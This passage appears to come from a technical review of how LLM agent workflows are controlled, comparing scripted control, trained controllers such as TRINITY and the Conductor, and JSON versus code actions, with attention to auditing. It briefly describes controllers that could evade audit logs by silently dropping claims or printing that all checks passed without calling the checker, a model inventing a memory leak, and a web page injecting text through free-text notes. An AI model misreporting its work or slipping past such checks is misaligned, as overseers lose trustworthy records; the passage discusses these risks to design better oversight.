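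Lwin and Kumar translated each program several times. Accuracy is the share of tests on which the translation behaved like the original. A run succeeded only if the translation ran without errors and passed every test. The last two columns give the 5th percentile of accuracy for each program and the average accuracy of its worst tenth of runs.

| Model | Control | Accuracy | Success | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
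|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Script | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Script | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Script | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

The script had slightly higher accuracy, but the model produced a fully working translation more often when it was in charge. These results can both be true if the script's failures were milder. If we count successful runs as fully accurate, the failed runs with Claude averaged about 0.65 accuracy under the script and 0.56 under the model.

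Lwin and Kumar conclude that the script reduces variation between runs, but this holds clearly only for Grok. With GPT-5.1, the 5th percentile was 0.007 below the mean under the script and 0.006 below it under the model, so the script's worst cases were better only because its average was better. Lwin and Kumar don't give confidence intervals or the number of runs per program. They also describe a measure of how consistent the sequences of tool calls were, which would be the most direct test of repeatability, but report no results for it.

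The difference in cost is much larger. For the numerical and file-handling programs, the model in charge often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, compared with 400,000 to 700,000 for the script. Across the experiment, the model in charge used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as the script. For one group of programs, a successful translation cost more than $140 with the model in charge and about $40 with the script.

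The extra tokens may also explain the model's higher success rate, since it could keep repairing a translation for longer. A useful follow-up experiment would give the script the same budget, for example by letting it start again when a translation fails its tests. Schabert and Peters found the opposite effect on cost, with releasing steps one at a time costing 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as the prompt. Their server controlled the order, but the model still had to request each step and report on it, whereas Lwin and Kumar's script made those decisions instead of the model.

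Accuracy differences of 0.002 to 0.005 are too small to trust here because the test results are inconsistent. The original COBOL programs passed 8,886 tests, while the Python translations passed 9,006 under the script and 8,986 under the model. A faithful translation should not pass tests that its original fails, and most of the originals' 274 failures in the debugging module should have carried over. For the numerical programs, the number of tests also differs, with 4,369 for the originals and 4,407 for the script's translations. The totals for the translations don't match their own rows, which add up to 9,084 and 9,029. The gap in token use, however, is too large for these errors to explain.

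The model in charge had only six tools, but one of them let it run any shell command, so its effective action set was nearly unlimited. The experiment therefore doesn't test a restricted controller either.

### Travel plans with the rules in code

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, report a larger advantage for scripts. In their design, an expert writes the procedure as a program that calls a model only for limited subtasks, such as choosing a restaurant. They tested it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a plan must meet the user's requests and obey common-sense rules, such as returning to the starting city and not visiting a restaurant twice.

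The script produced fully valid plans for 35.56% of tasks, compared with 18.00% for the best baseline, a Google travel planner in which several models work together. That planner is also called ATLAS but is unrelated to the COBOL system. The script's advantage came from the common-sense rules, most of which the code enforced. Its plans met all of these rules 54.44% of the time, compared with 31.00% for ATLAS. ATLAS did slightly better on the user's own requests, which the code mostly did not check, with 42.00% against 38.89%.

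The two headline figures may come from different sets of tasks. The results table lists 1,000 test tasks for both, but the script's 35.56%, 54.44% and 38.89% match 64, 98 and 70 out of 180, the size of the benchmark's separate validation set. ATLAS's 18.00% cannot come from 180 tasks. The script may still be better, but the paper does not show that it is twice as good.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the script did better because it contained more rules than the baselines' prompts. They added all of its rules to those prompts and ran 100 tasks. The script scored 37.20, ATLAS 24.50 and an ordinary ReAct agent 17.00. This is the right kind of comparison, but the scores are hard to interpret. The paper defines them as the average of two shares, the share of common-sense rules a plan meets and the share of user requests it meets. By that formula, the main results come to about 71 for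 the script and 64 for ATLAS, even without the extra rules in ATLAS's prompt. The 100 tasks were chosen to resemble the full set, so their scores should not be so much lower.

A simpler example of the benefit of enforcement comes from a live system. When a Java program runs out of memory, an engineer may save a copy of its memory for analysis, which briefly freezes the server. About six incidents per quarter involved freezing a server that was still handling users' requests, but there were none after Qiu and colleagues changed the script to require that the server be out of service first.

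### Should a model ever decide what comes next?

Qi and colleagues argue that a model should never sample the control flow of a workflow with a known structure. Better prompts and stronger models make errors rarer without eliminating them, so in their view only code can guarantee the sequence of steps. They extend this argument to restricted controllers, since a model whose calls all fit the schema can still skip a step or stop early. Writing a plan before acting does not solve the problem either, because the model samples the plan.

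The argument is convincing for decisions whose answer is known in advance, such as whether to fetch the fifth of eight web pages. After a failed check in the briefing system, however, the choice between looking for a better source and changing the claim depends on what the checker found. A script can make that choice the same way every time, but it may still choose wrongly.

Qi and colleagues allow for such cases more than their slogan suggests. In their design, a function may prompt the model to choose the next stage and then branch on its choice. It may also let the model choose each step of an open-ended search within a loop whose length the code limits. A model that chooses among permitted stages is a controller with a fixed action set, so the practical disagreement is about how many decisions to leave to the model.

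Their main evidence is an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 86.8% on the OSWorld benchmark with at most 15 steps per task. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. These overall scores are not directly comparable, because the new agent attempted only three of the benchmark's areas and the leaderboard score includes others. The agent also scored higher in each of those three areas, for example 80.0% against 60.2% on tasks that involve several programs. But it differs from the leaderboard entry in much more than control flow, so the higher scores may not be due to control flow alone.

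The usual objection to scripts is that they fail on cases their writers did not foresee. *Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about mobile networks, where a script can fail when the network is not in the expected state and needs many extra branches to handle variation. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that models with a procedure in their prompt usually used common sense to handle situations the procedure did not cover, though not always accurately.

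The experiment by Garigipati and colleagues does not test that reply. They had four models assign an internet address to a device. The agent either received the procedure as text, in one of three ways, or called a single tool that carried out all the steps. The single tool was fastest and had the fewest errors. Every run used the same request for a device with a preassigned address, so no run tested the tool on a case that its programmers had not planned for. In a separate stress test with procedures of up to 50 steps in the prompt, all the models became less reliable as the procedures got longer.

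How a script handles an unexpected case depends on whether its authors included checks for bad data. Qiu and colleagues describe a system that sorts crash reports from an Android app. If it has no procedure for a type of crash, it stops and reports this. When they removed a similar check from the Java system, the model received an empty memory file and invented a memory leak to explain it. Authors can't foresee every case, but they can often define valid input and make the script stop when it is missing. The briefing script could do this if the checker also had to confirm that each source was about the right company.

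The designer of a procedure has little to foresee when the subject already supplies the stages, as it does with customs codes. The tariff is organised into chapters, headings and subheadings, so the script in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) narrows the choice in that order. A model can reconsider a candidate within a stage, for instance when a note excludes the product from a chapter, but it can't change the order of the stages. The system chose the correct six-digit code for 64.2% of products. The paper did not test a version with the same stages in a prompt, so the result does not show how much the fixed order helped.

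### State machines that grow during a run

A state machine can also gain states while it runs. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested this with a puzzle. An agent places objects on a device and must work out which ones activate it and whether they must be on it together. In the main condition, the rule changes partway through without notice.

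The basic state machine has four states: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence, and verify the answer. In the extended version, a smaller model monitors the run and rates from 0 to 10 whether a rule has stopped working. If the score is 6 or higher, the software adds a state with instructions for investigating a rule change and notifies the agent.

The agent reached the right answer in 68.0% of 50 runs with the fixed machine and 90.0% of 50 runs with the growing one, compared with 70% of runs without a state machine. The fixed machine improved reasoning when the agent kept testing after the change and activated the device again. In those cases, it was right in 93.9% of runs, compared with 73.3% without the machine. But in 28% of all runs with the fixed machine, the agent triggered the change and submitted its old answer without activating the device again. The growing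 machine reduced this to 6%.

The notification alone, rather than the added state, may have caused the improvement by prompting the agent to continue testing. Alderete and colleagues did not test a notification without a new state. They also wrote all four possible additions beforehand, so the machine could grow only in ways they had anticipated. The additions did not reliably help when the device worked only 70% of the time or when the order of the objects mattered, even though two of the four were designed for these cases.

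In the briefing system, a monitor could look for signs that the sources are about the wrong company and add a state in which the controller has to confirm the company's identity. Developers who anticipated this problem could also put that state in the stage table from the start. Adding it only when needed keeps the table short, but doesn't help with problems nobody anticipated.

### Free work up to a fixed check

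The Deterministic Envelope, which Mandl and colleagues proposed in October 2026, does not require developers to foresee the steps a model will take. A run starts from an approved state, and the model can then work in any order within a bounded region, where nothing it produces is official. At the end, an exit check compares the result with conditions the developers fixed before the run, and only a result that meets them becomes the new approved state.

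Mandl and colleagues compare results only by the properties that later steps use. If the function $\pi$ extracts these properties from a result $y$, equivalence means:

$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

Equivalence is stricter than acceptance, because the exit conditions can allow several results with different properties.

Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has to make a payment service reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). The exit check has seven conditions:

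- the service rejects invalid numbers with a specified error code;
- all existing tests still pass;
- the code uses no new external library outside an approved list;
- the public interface is unchanged;
- a security scan finds no new problem of medium or higher severity;
- the agent has changed files only in the payments folder;
- the tests for the new feature are unaltered.

In one run, the agent writes the validation itself and meets all seven conditions. In another, it uses a library that is not on the approved list, so the check rejects the result even though the code may work. In a third, it structures the validation differently but still meets all seven conditions, so the result is equivalent to the first.

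The check can miss a difference that nobody specified. Suppose one version accepts IBANs in lowercase letters and another rejects them. If the requirement and the tests don't cover lowercase, both versions pass and count as equivalent, even if customers notice the difference. Developers can add a condition for later runs, but the approved version is already in use.

For the briefing, this design would keep the stage table's rule that only a checked draft can become final, but drop the restrictions on the steps the controller takes before then. After the comment about the wrong company, the controller could explain the mistake to the researcher in its own words and start again. If it deleted the three claims and tried to release the rest, the exit check would reject the draft because the checker had not passed that version.

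Some actions have effects before the exit check. If the controller had the researcher email the company to ask for a figure, rejecting the draft later would not recall the email. Mandl and colleagues therefore require a separate control before any action that the system can't isolate or undo. The agent must also be unable to change the conditions, so the example protects its tests.

Mandl and colleagues present the Envelope as a concept and have not tested it experimentally. They recommend it mainly for work that is much easier to check than to produce. Comparing a claim with the passage it cites fits that description. Deciding whether a briefing has left out something important may take as much research as writing it, so a person would probably still have to decide that.

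## Choosing from a list against writing instructions or code

When the checker commented that three sources were about the wrong company, a controller that wrote its own instructions could have explained the mistake to the researcher, while one with a fixed action set could at best have asked a person. How much this freedom helps depends on how often such cases arise and how well the controller writes.

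### What a list leaves out

In the briefing system, the seven actions leave at least four gaps:

| What the controller needs | With free text or code | With the seven actions |
|---|---|---|
| A new subtask | It asks the researcher whether two companies share the name | It can request only a source, an update or an opposing view |
| An instruction fitted to one worker | It reminds a writer that tends to round figures to copy them exactly | It sends the standard instruction |
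| A loop over many calls | It writes three lines of code that research forty claims | It picks `ask_researcher` forty times |
| A clarifying exchange | It answers when the researcher asks whether to use the group or the division figure | It repeats the task or passes the question to a person |

The loop is the least serious gap, because a controller can get the same result by repeating a listed action. Repeating the action is slow, and the controller could skip a claim at each repetition. Developers who expect long lists of claims can add an action that researches every claim in a list.

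The other three gaps concern the content of messages, which no sequence of listed actions can fully supply. Liu and Xiong's controller could forward the checker's comment to the researcher, but it could not send a conclusion of its own, such as that the half-year number is sufficient.

### Two controllers for the same seven models

The Japanese company Sakana AI published two controllers in December 2025 that differ in this respect. Both direct GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open models, one of which appears twice, with and without reasoning. The controller in *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) only picks from a list, as Puppeteer does. The controller in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) writes an instruction for every step.

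TRINITY's controller is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. At each turn it reads the user's question and the transcript, but the software discards any text it generates. Instead, the software takes the 1,024 numbers that represent the model's internal state near the end of the text, written $h$, and multiplies them by a matrix:

$$z = Wh, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{10 \times 1024}$$

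Seven of the ten numbers in $z$ are scores for the seven models, and the other three are scores for roles. A thinker plans or criticises, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. The software adds a prewritten prompt for the role and sends it to the chosen model with the whole transcript. The run ends when a verifier accepts or after five turns. With seven models and three roles, the controller has 21 possible actions per turn and about 4 million possible five-turn sequences.

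TRINITY's controller can't write instructions, but a worker acting as a thinker can. The thinker adds a plan to the transcript, where the next model reads it, and may suggest who should act next. Free text therefore still steers the run, although it comes from a worker. An auditor could easily count the controller's choices but would still have to read the thinkers' plans to know what the other models were trying to do.

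Xu and colleagues trained only the matrix and some scaling factors inside the small model, fewer than 20,000 numbers in total. They used an evolution strategy, which in each round makes 32 slightly altered copies of these numbers, scores each copy on 16 runs, and moves the original towards the copies that solved the most problems. REINFORCE, the method behind Puppeteer, did much worse, reaching 25.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 61.5% for the evolution strategy. Xu and colleagues explain that each number has only a tiny influence on a reward that is either 0 or 1, so its effect is hard to distinguish from noise.

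The Conductor has 7 billion parameters and writes a complete plan of up to five steps before any model has replied. The plan consists of three lists. In this format, a plan for the briefing could look like this:

```python
model_id    = [4, 1, 4]
subtasks    = ["Find out which of the two companies the user means",
               "Rewrite claims 2, 4 and 7 from sources on that company",
               "Check the new claims and list any without a source"]
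access_list = [[], ["all"], ["all"]]
```

The first list gives the model for each step, and the last sets whether that model is shown all earlier steps or none. Without the instructions in the middle, only about 290,000 plans would be possible. Nielsen and colleagues also tried a version that could choose which earlier replies to show each model, but it did no better overall.

They trained the Conductor on 960 problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. For each question, the Conductor wrote 64 plans. A plan scored 0 if the software could not parse it, 0.5 if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. The update for plan $i$ depends on how its score $r_i$ compares with the group:

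$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{64})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{64})}$$

If 16 of the 64 plans are right and the others run but fail, each right plan gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes everything in the right plans more likely, including the wording of their instructions.

### Their scores

During training and in most tests, each of the seven models could write at most 4,096 tokens per reply, with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. The first three rows of the table show tests that neither controller had trained on, run under these limits. In the last row, the models had no such limits.

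| Test | Questions | TRINITY | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 50.00 | 66.67 |
| BigCodeBench (programming with libraries) | 148 | 35.80 | 37.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 76.82 | 81.31 |
| LiveCodeBench, limits lifted | 175 | 86.2 | 83.93 |

Both papers list the same scores for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude working alone on the first three tests, so the test conditions were probably the same. The Conductor leads by five questions on AIME, three on BigCodeBench and nine on GPQA. TRINITY leads by about four questions on LiveCodeBench, but part of that lead may come from different test conditions, since GPT-5 alone scored 83.8 in the TRINITY paper and 82.90 in the Conductor paper.

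The action set is only one of many differences between the controllers. The Conductor is more than ten times as large, was trained by a different method, and has four worked examples of plans in its prompt. TRINITY has the advantage of seeing each reply before it chooses the next step. We can rule out the amount of text the models wrote as a difference. Averaged over the four kinds of problem in the training data, runs used 2,048 tokens with TRINITY and 1,820 with the Conductor.

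The action set partly determines how large the controller must be. *SciOrch* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter controller to break scientific questions into subtasks for 16 commercial models. In early trials, a 4-billion-parameter version produced no valid subtasks. A controller the size of TRINITY's would probably have done no better, so a fixed list allows the use of a controller that is too small to write plans.

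### What the written instructions add

Nielsen and colleagues also trained a Conductor with 3 billion parameters. By the end of training, it chose the three strongest models in the same proportions as the 7-billion-parameter version, but it scored lower on LiveCodeBench. They attribute the gap to the larger model's better instructions. In one example from the paper, the user had asked for an answer without explanations, and the smaller Conductor passed that instruction on to the first model, so the next model had no working to check.

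This comparison does not isolate the instructions, because two controllers can choose the same models equally often and still put them in a different order or use them on different questions. A better test is an experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues retrained the 7-billion Conductor without instructions of its own. It still chose the models, their order and what each could read, but every model received the same prompt, "Solve the user question". The table compares the results with the other controllers under the token limits:

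| Controller | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | 64.29 | 89.33 | 93.14 | 42.63 | 72.35 |
| Conductor with one fixed prompt | 58.62 | 88.50 | 92.75 | 41.95 | 70.46 |
| Conductor without example plans | 54.86 | 82.00 | 92.69 | 41.50 | 67.76 |
| TRINITY | 61.46 | 88.00 | 91.56 | 40.72 | 70.44 |

Without the instructions, the Conductor scored 5.7 points lower in programming and less than one point lower on mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and general reasoning (RLPR). Nielsen and colleagues explain that programming problems have many constraints and format rules, while the other questions are usually a few sentences long. The full Conductor's programming score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the score without instructions varied as much, the drop is about two standard errors of the difference, so removing the instructions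 is a likely but not certain cause.

Without its instructions, the Conductor averages almost exactly the same score as TRINITY. This is partly a coincidence, since TRINITY does better in programming and worse on the other three tests. But it suggests that the ability to write instructions accounts for much of the gap between the two systems on these tests, despite their difference in size.

In other settings, a fixed list could reduce performance by more or less than 5.7 points. A single prompt is the shortest possible list, and developers would normally write more than one. Many of the Conductor's instructions follow a few patterns, such as devising an algorithm, implementing the previous model's plan, or checking an answer and its format. A list of twenty such instructions might recover most of the loss, but Nielsen and colleagues did not test one. On the other hand, the models in these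 tests always received the user's full question, so a generic prompt left out little. The briefing's researcher receives only what the controller sends it, so a missing instruction would do more harm there.

Free-form instructions can also describe the wrong task, a mistake that choosing from a fixed list rules out. In two of the printed examples, the Conductor's instructions describe a different programming problem from the one shown as the user's question. The figures may be mixed up, because in one of them the models' answer also addresses the problem in the instructions. If the instructions are genuine, they would have passed any schema that accepts a string.

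### Knowing the workers

A controller gains more from choosing workers suited to each step than from writing their instructions. Nielsen and colleagues tested this by sending every step of the Conductor's plans to GPT-5. Averaged over AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA without token limits, this scored 69.8, compared with 68.6 for GPT-5 answering alone and 72.9 for the Conductor with its own choice of models. The plans and instructions therefore added about one point, and the choice among different models added about three more.

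Models that have not been trained as controllers often lack this knowledge. When Xu and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose from TRINITY's list, it averaged 53.76 on the four tests in the previous table. (The paper's text gives 64.14, but the individual scores average 53.76.) Under the same limits, Gemini averaged 64.14 when it answered the questions itself. GPT-5 also did worse as a controller when Nielsen and colleagues had it write free-form plans for all seven models, averaging 60.0 on four tests compared with 72.2 when it answered alone. It relied too much on the weaker models. For example, it gave one of them the final check, and that model broke the required format. With only the three strongest models to choose from, GPT-5 as controller reached 70.0 and Gemini 71.6. The trained Conductor reached 75.6.

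These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may judge their workers better. But poor choices lowered scores by 10 points or more in both designs, far more than the 2-point difference between the Conductor and its version without instructions.

### The 2026 successors

Sakana AI has since turned both designs into a commercial product. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a controller, Fugu, that chooses from an even shorter list than TRINITY's. According to the report, Sakana AI dropped the roles because a simpler decision adds less delay. The controller decides only which model gets the query, and the software again ignores any text it writes. According to *How Fugu Is Implemented*, a developer's analysis, Fugu uses one worker per turn, while the more expensive Fugu-Ultra runs a planned workflow with several steps.

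The product page, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, compares two beta versions, which seem to correspond to these designs, with the models they could call:

| Test | Best single model | fugu-mini | fugu-ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.4 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| SWE-Pro (software repair) | 53.4 | 51.3 | 54.2 |

On all three tests, fugu-mini is about two points below the best single model and fugu-ultra about one point above it. A user who knew in advance which model was best for a test would gain nothing from fugu-mini. The comparison is weak evidence about written instructions, because a workflow with several steps also uses more model calls.

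*GVS5H* (2026), which describes another system for coordinating models, places TRINITY on the boundary between trained controllers and pipelines with fixed roles. Fugu moves away from such pipelines by removing the roles, but its controller has less to decide at each turn.

### Function calls against prompted text

Some comparisons keep the list of actions and change only the format in which a model names them. *AgentArch* (2025), a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, compared function calling with ReAct's plain-text actions on two office procedures. One handles requests for time off with 3 agents and 8 tools, and the other routes customers' requests with 9 agents and 31 tools. A run succeeded only if the system used the right tools with the right arguments and reached the right decision.

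The table covers the version in which a controller assigns all tasks and relays all messages between agents. The last two columns show how often models named a tool or agent that does not exist. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Time off: ReAct | Time off: function calls | Routing: ReAct | Routing: function calls | Invented names in routing: ReAct | Invented names in routing: function calls |
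|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7 | 58.8 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 77.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.6 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 63.2 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 2.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 96.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

Function calling did at least as well for every model except Llama, which failed almost everywhere. It also nearly eliminated invented names, as strict mode did in Wang and Sang's experiment. The advantage was less consistent when a single agent had all the tools. On time-off requests, GPT-4.1-mini scored 51.2% with ReAct and 35.4% with function calls. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored higher with ReAct, 52.7% against 31.7%, when it had no extra tools for arithmetic and note-taking. ReAct likely did better because it made these models write out their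 reasoning, which helps with counting days of leave.

Both formats gave the models the same tools, so neither allowed more freedom. The results support using function calls to name listed actions, but they are not evidence against controllers that write their own instructions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may make fewer formatting errors with ReAct.

### Function calls against programs

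Code removes more of the limits of a fixed list. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes CodeAct, a design in which every action is a piece of Python. In one action, the model can apply the same tools to each of several items, pass one tool's output to another, or branch on a result. With JSON calls, developers would have to build a special tool to imitate an if-statement.

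Wang and colleagues tested 17 models that wrote their actions as code, JSON or plain text. On tasks that needed a single call, JSON was the best format for five of the nine commercial models and code for the other four. On 82 tasks that usually needed several calls to several tools, code was best for seven of the nine. GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) solved 74.4% of these tasks with code, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text. It also needed fewer turns with code, an average of 5.5 compared with about 7.6 for the other formats. Since code had no clear advantage on single calls, the gain probably came from combining tools rather than from the models' familiarity with Python.

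Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, repeated the comparison in August 2026 with 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They took 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. In one condition, the model made JSON calls. In the other, it wrote a Python script that called the same functions. This table gives the average accuracy for groups of models:

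| Models | JSON calls | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Five Claude models (Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5) | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 73.9 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini | 81.0 | 57.4 |
| All 14 | 78.6 | 77.0 |

Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, as Patel and colleagues emphasise, but the average over all models is slightly lower with code. The other three models all wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed. Patel and colleagues treat this as a gap in capability that newer models have closed, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had the fault, while GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, did not. A harness could probably repair such scripts before running them, much as a matching parser repaired the missing calls in Wang and Sang's tests.

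Much of the GPT-5.6 models' improvement comes from a low starting point, since their accuracy with code, 82.4, is about the same as GPT-4o's accuracy with JSON, 81.9.

Two other tests address loops and chains more directly. When a task required many independent calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 made all of them in JSON for up to 70 calls. Its accuracy with JSON fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100, while its accuracy with code stayed at 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls in JSON. Code used fewer tokens than JSON starting at about 26 calls.

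The other test used chains of 2 to 20 calls, each needing the result of the one before. Sonnet 5 scored 80.8% with JSON and 96.2% with code, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with code, dropping from 88.5% to 73.1%. These results do not show that code handles tool results better, because the benchmark's functions only returned their own arguments. In one example, the task was to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The model's script called the circle function, ignored the result, and calculated the circumference itself. A controller could not do this with a real researcher, whose findings it does not know in advance.

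### Fewer tools, same reach

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) comes close to varying only the action set. It tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with all their tools, with only a command line, and with only a code-execution tool. According to Patel and colleagues' summary, limiting the agents to code execution changed the share of solved tasks by less than three percentage points. On a set of software repairs, the restriction changed the cost significantly for Codex but not for Claude Code.

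For Codex, the restriction was a rule in the prompt, and the agent followed it closely. It used the forbidden file-editing tool 4 to 7 times per condition, compared with 344 times when the tool was allowed.

The small effect on success is unsurprising, since a command line or a Python interpreter leaves the effective action set nearly unlimited, as the shell did in the COBOL experiment. The Conductor's version with one fixed prompt is the clearest test of what a controller loses when it can't write instructions, because it changed the effective action set and kept the model, the workers and the training method the same.

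### What code does to the log

Suppose the briefing controller may write programs that call its workers, and it outputs this one:

```python
for claim in failed_claims:
    reply = ask_researcher("find_source", claim)
    if not reply.found:
        ask_writer("remove_claim", claim)
```

If the harness logs only the controller's output, the trace contains a single call to a tool such as `execute`, with the program's text as its argument. An auditor can see that the program may remove claims, but not which ones it removed or how often it called the researcher. Those facts depend on the replies, so the harness has to record the removals and calls while the program runs.

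One way to do this is to log inside the functions that the program calls. In Patel and colleagues' system, each Python function passes its name and arguments to one shared routine. In a real harness, that routine could check every inner call against the schema and the stage table, reject it if it fails, and write the usual entry to the trace. The program could then call `accept`, but the call would fail for an unchecked draft. The query for drafts accepted without a check would work unchanged.

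This covers only what the program does through these functions. Python code can also edit the draft directly, write a file or open a network connection, so the harness needs a sandbox that blocks such actions or at least records file changes and network requests. Even then, some steps inside the program are not recorded. If the controller writes a line that drops claim 4 from `failed_claims` before the loop starts, the log still contains every call the program made, and an auditor can find the omission only by reading the code.

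The program's printed output cannot replace the record of inner calls. When Patel and colleagues asked models which of several countries had the largest populations, some models printed the right answer from memory without looking up any of the countries. A briefing controller could likewise print that all claims have passed without having called the checker, so the harness should take the verdict from the checker's logged reply.

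Code is easier to audit than written instructions because its meaning does not depend on how a reader interprets it. An auditor can replay the program with the workers' stored replies, or change one reply and see which branch the program takes. To learn how a worker would have interpreted "give this a quick read", the auditor would need to run the worker again, possibly many times.

### Asking a person or extending the list

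Defenders of fixed lists can accept that all four gaps exist and reply that `ask_human` covers them, since a person can then do what free text would have done, with the decision on record.

This works only if the controller recognises that none of its other actions fits. The customer-routing task in *AgentArch* includes escalation to a person. When a controller directed the agents through function calls, GPT-4.1 reached the right final decision in more than 97% of routing runs, although it rarely got every tool call right as well. That is encouraging, but the developers had described in advance which cases to escalate. A controller facing a problem nobody described may send another standard request to the researcher because that looks like progress. *AgentArch* also does not test exchanges in which an agent has to clarify a request, and leaves them to future work.

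People's time also limits this solution. If a company produces 1,000 briefings a week and 5% of them end in a question that takes ten minutes to answer, answering the questions takes more than eight hours a week. Developers can also use the questions to find missing actions. If 30 of the 50 questions are about a company that shares its name with another, adding a `confirm_company` task for the researcher would remove those 30.

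For each addition, the developers have to write the instruction, test it, decide in which stages the controller may use it, and look for new loopholes like the one with `retry`. A longer list doesn't necessarily confuse the model much. When Patel and colleagues added irrelevant functions until there were 128, accuracy with JSON calls fell by an average of 2.3 points.

Adding an action to a trained controller takes more work. TRINITY's matrix has one row for each model and role, so adding a model or role requires a new row and further training on fresh runs. To handle changes in which workers are available, Nielsen and colleagues briefly trained the Conductor on random subsets of its seven models. It could then plan for whichever subset a user allowed. They did not test it with models outside those seven.

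Developers can also add a short free-text field to an action in the list. For example, `ask_researcher` could take an optional note of up to 200 characters, in which the controller could write that the 14% belongs to one division. Code would still check the task and the claim number, and an auditor could still count the calls without reading anything. But someone would have to read a sample of the notes, and a malicious web page that influenced the controller could use them to pass text to the researcher.

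A free-form controller could help developers write the list. They could run one on old cases, where its actions can't affect a client, then group its instructions and turn the most common groups into actions. The Conductor's repeated patterns suggest that a few dozen actions might cover most of the instructions a controller needs to give. The list would still lack actions for rare problems, and for those the system needs either a person on call or a controller that is allowed to write its own instructions.
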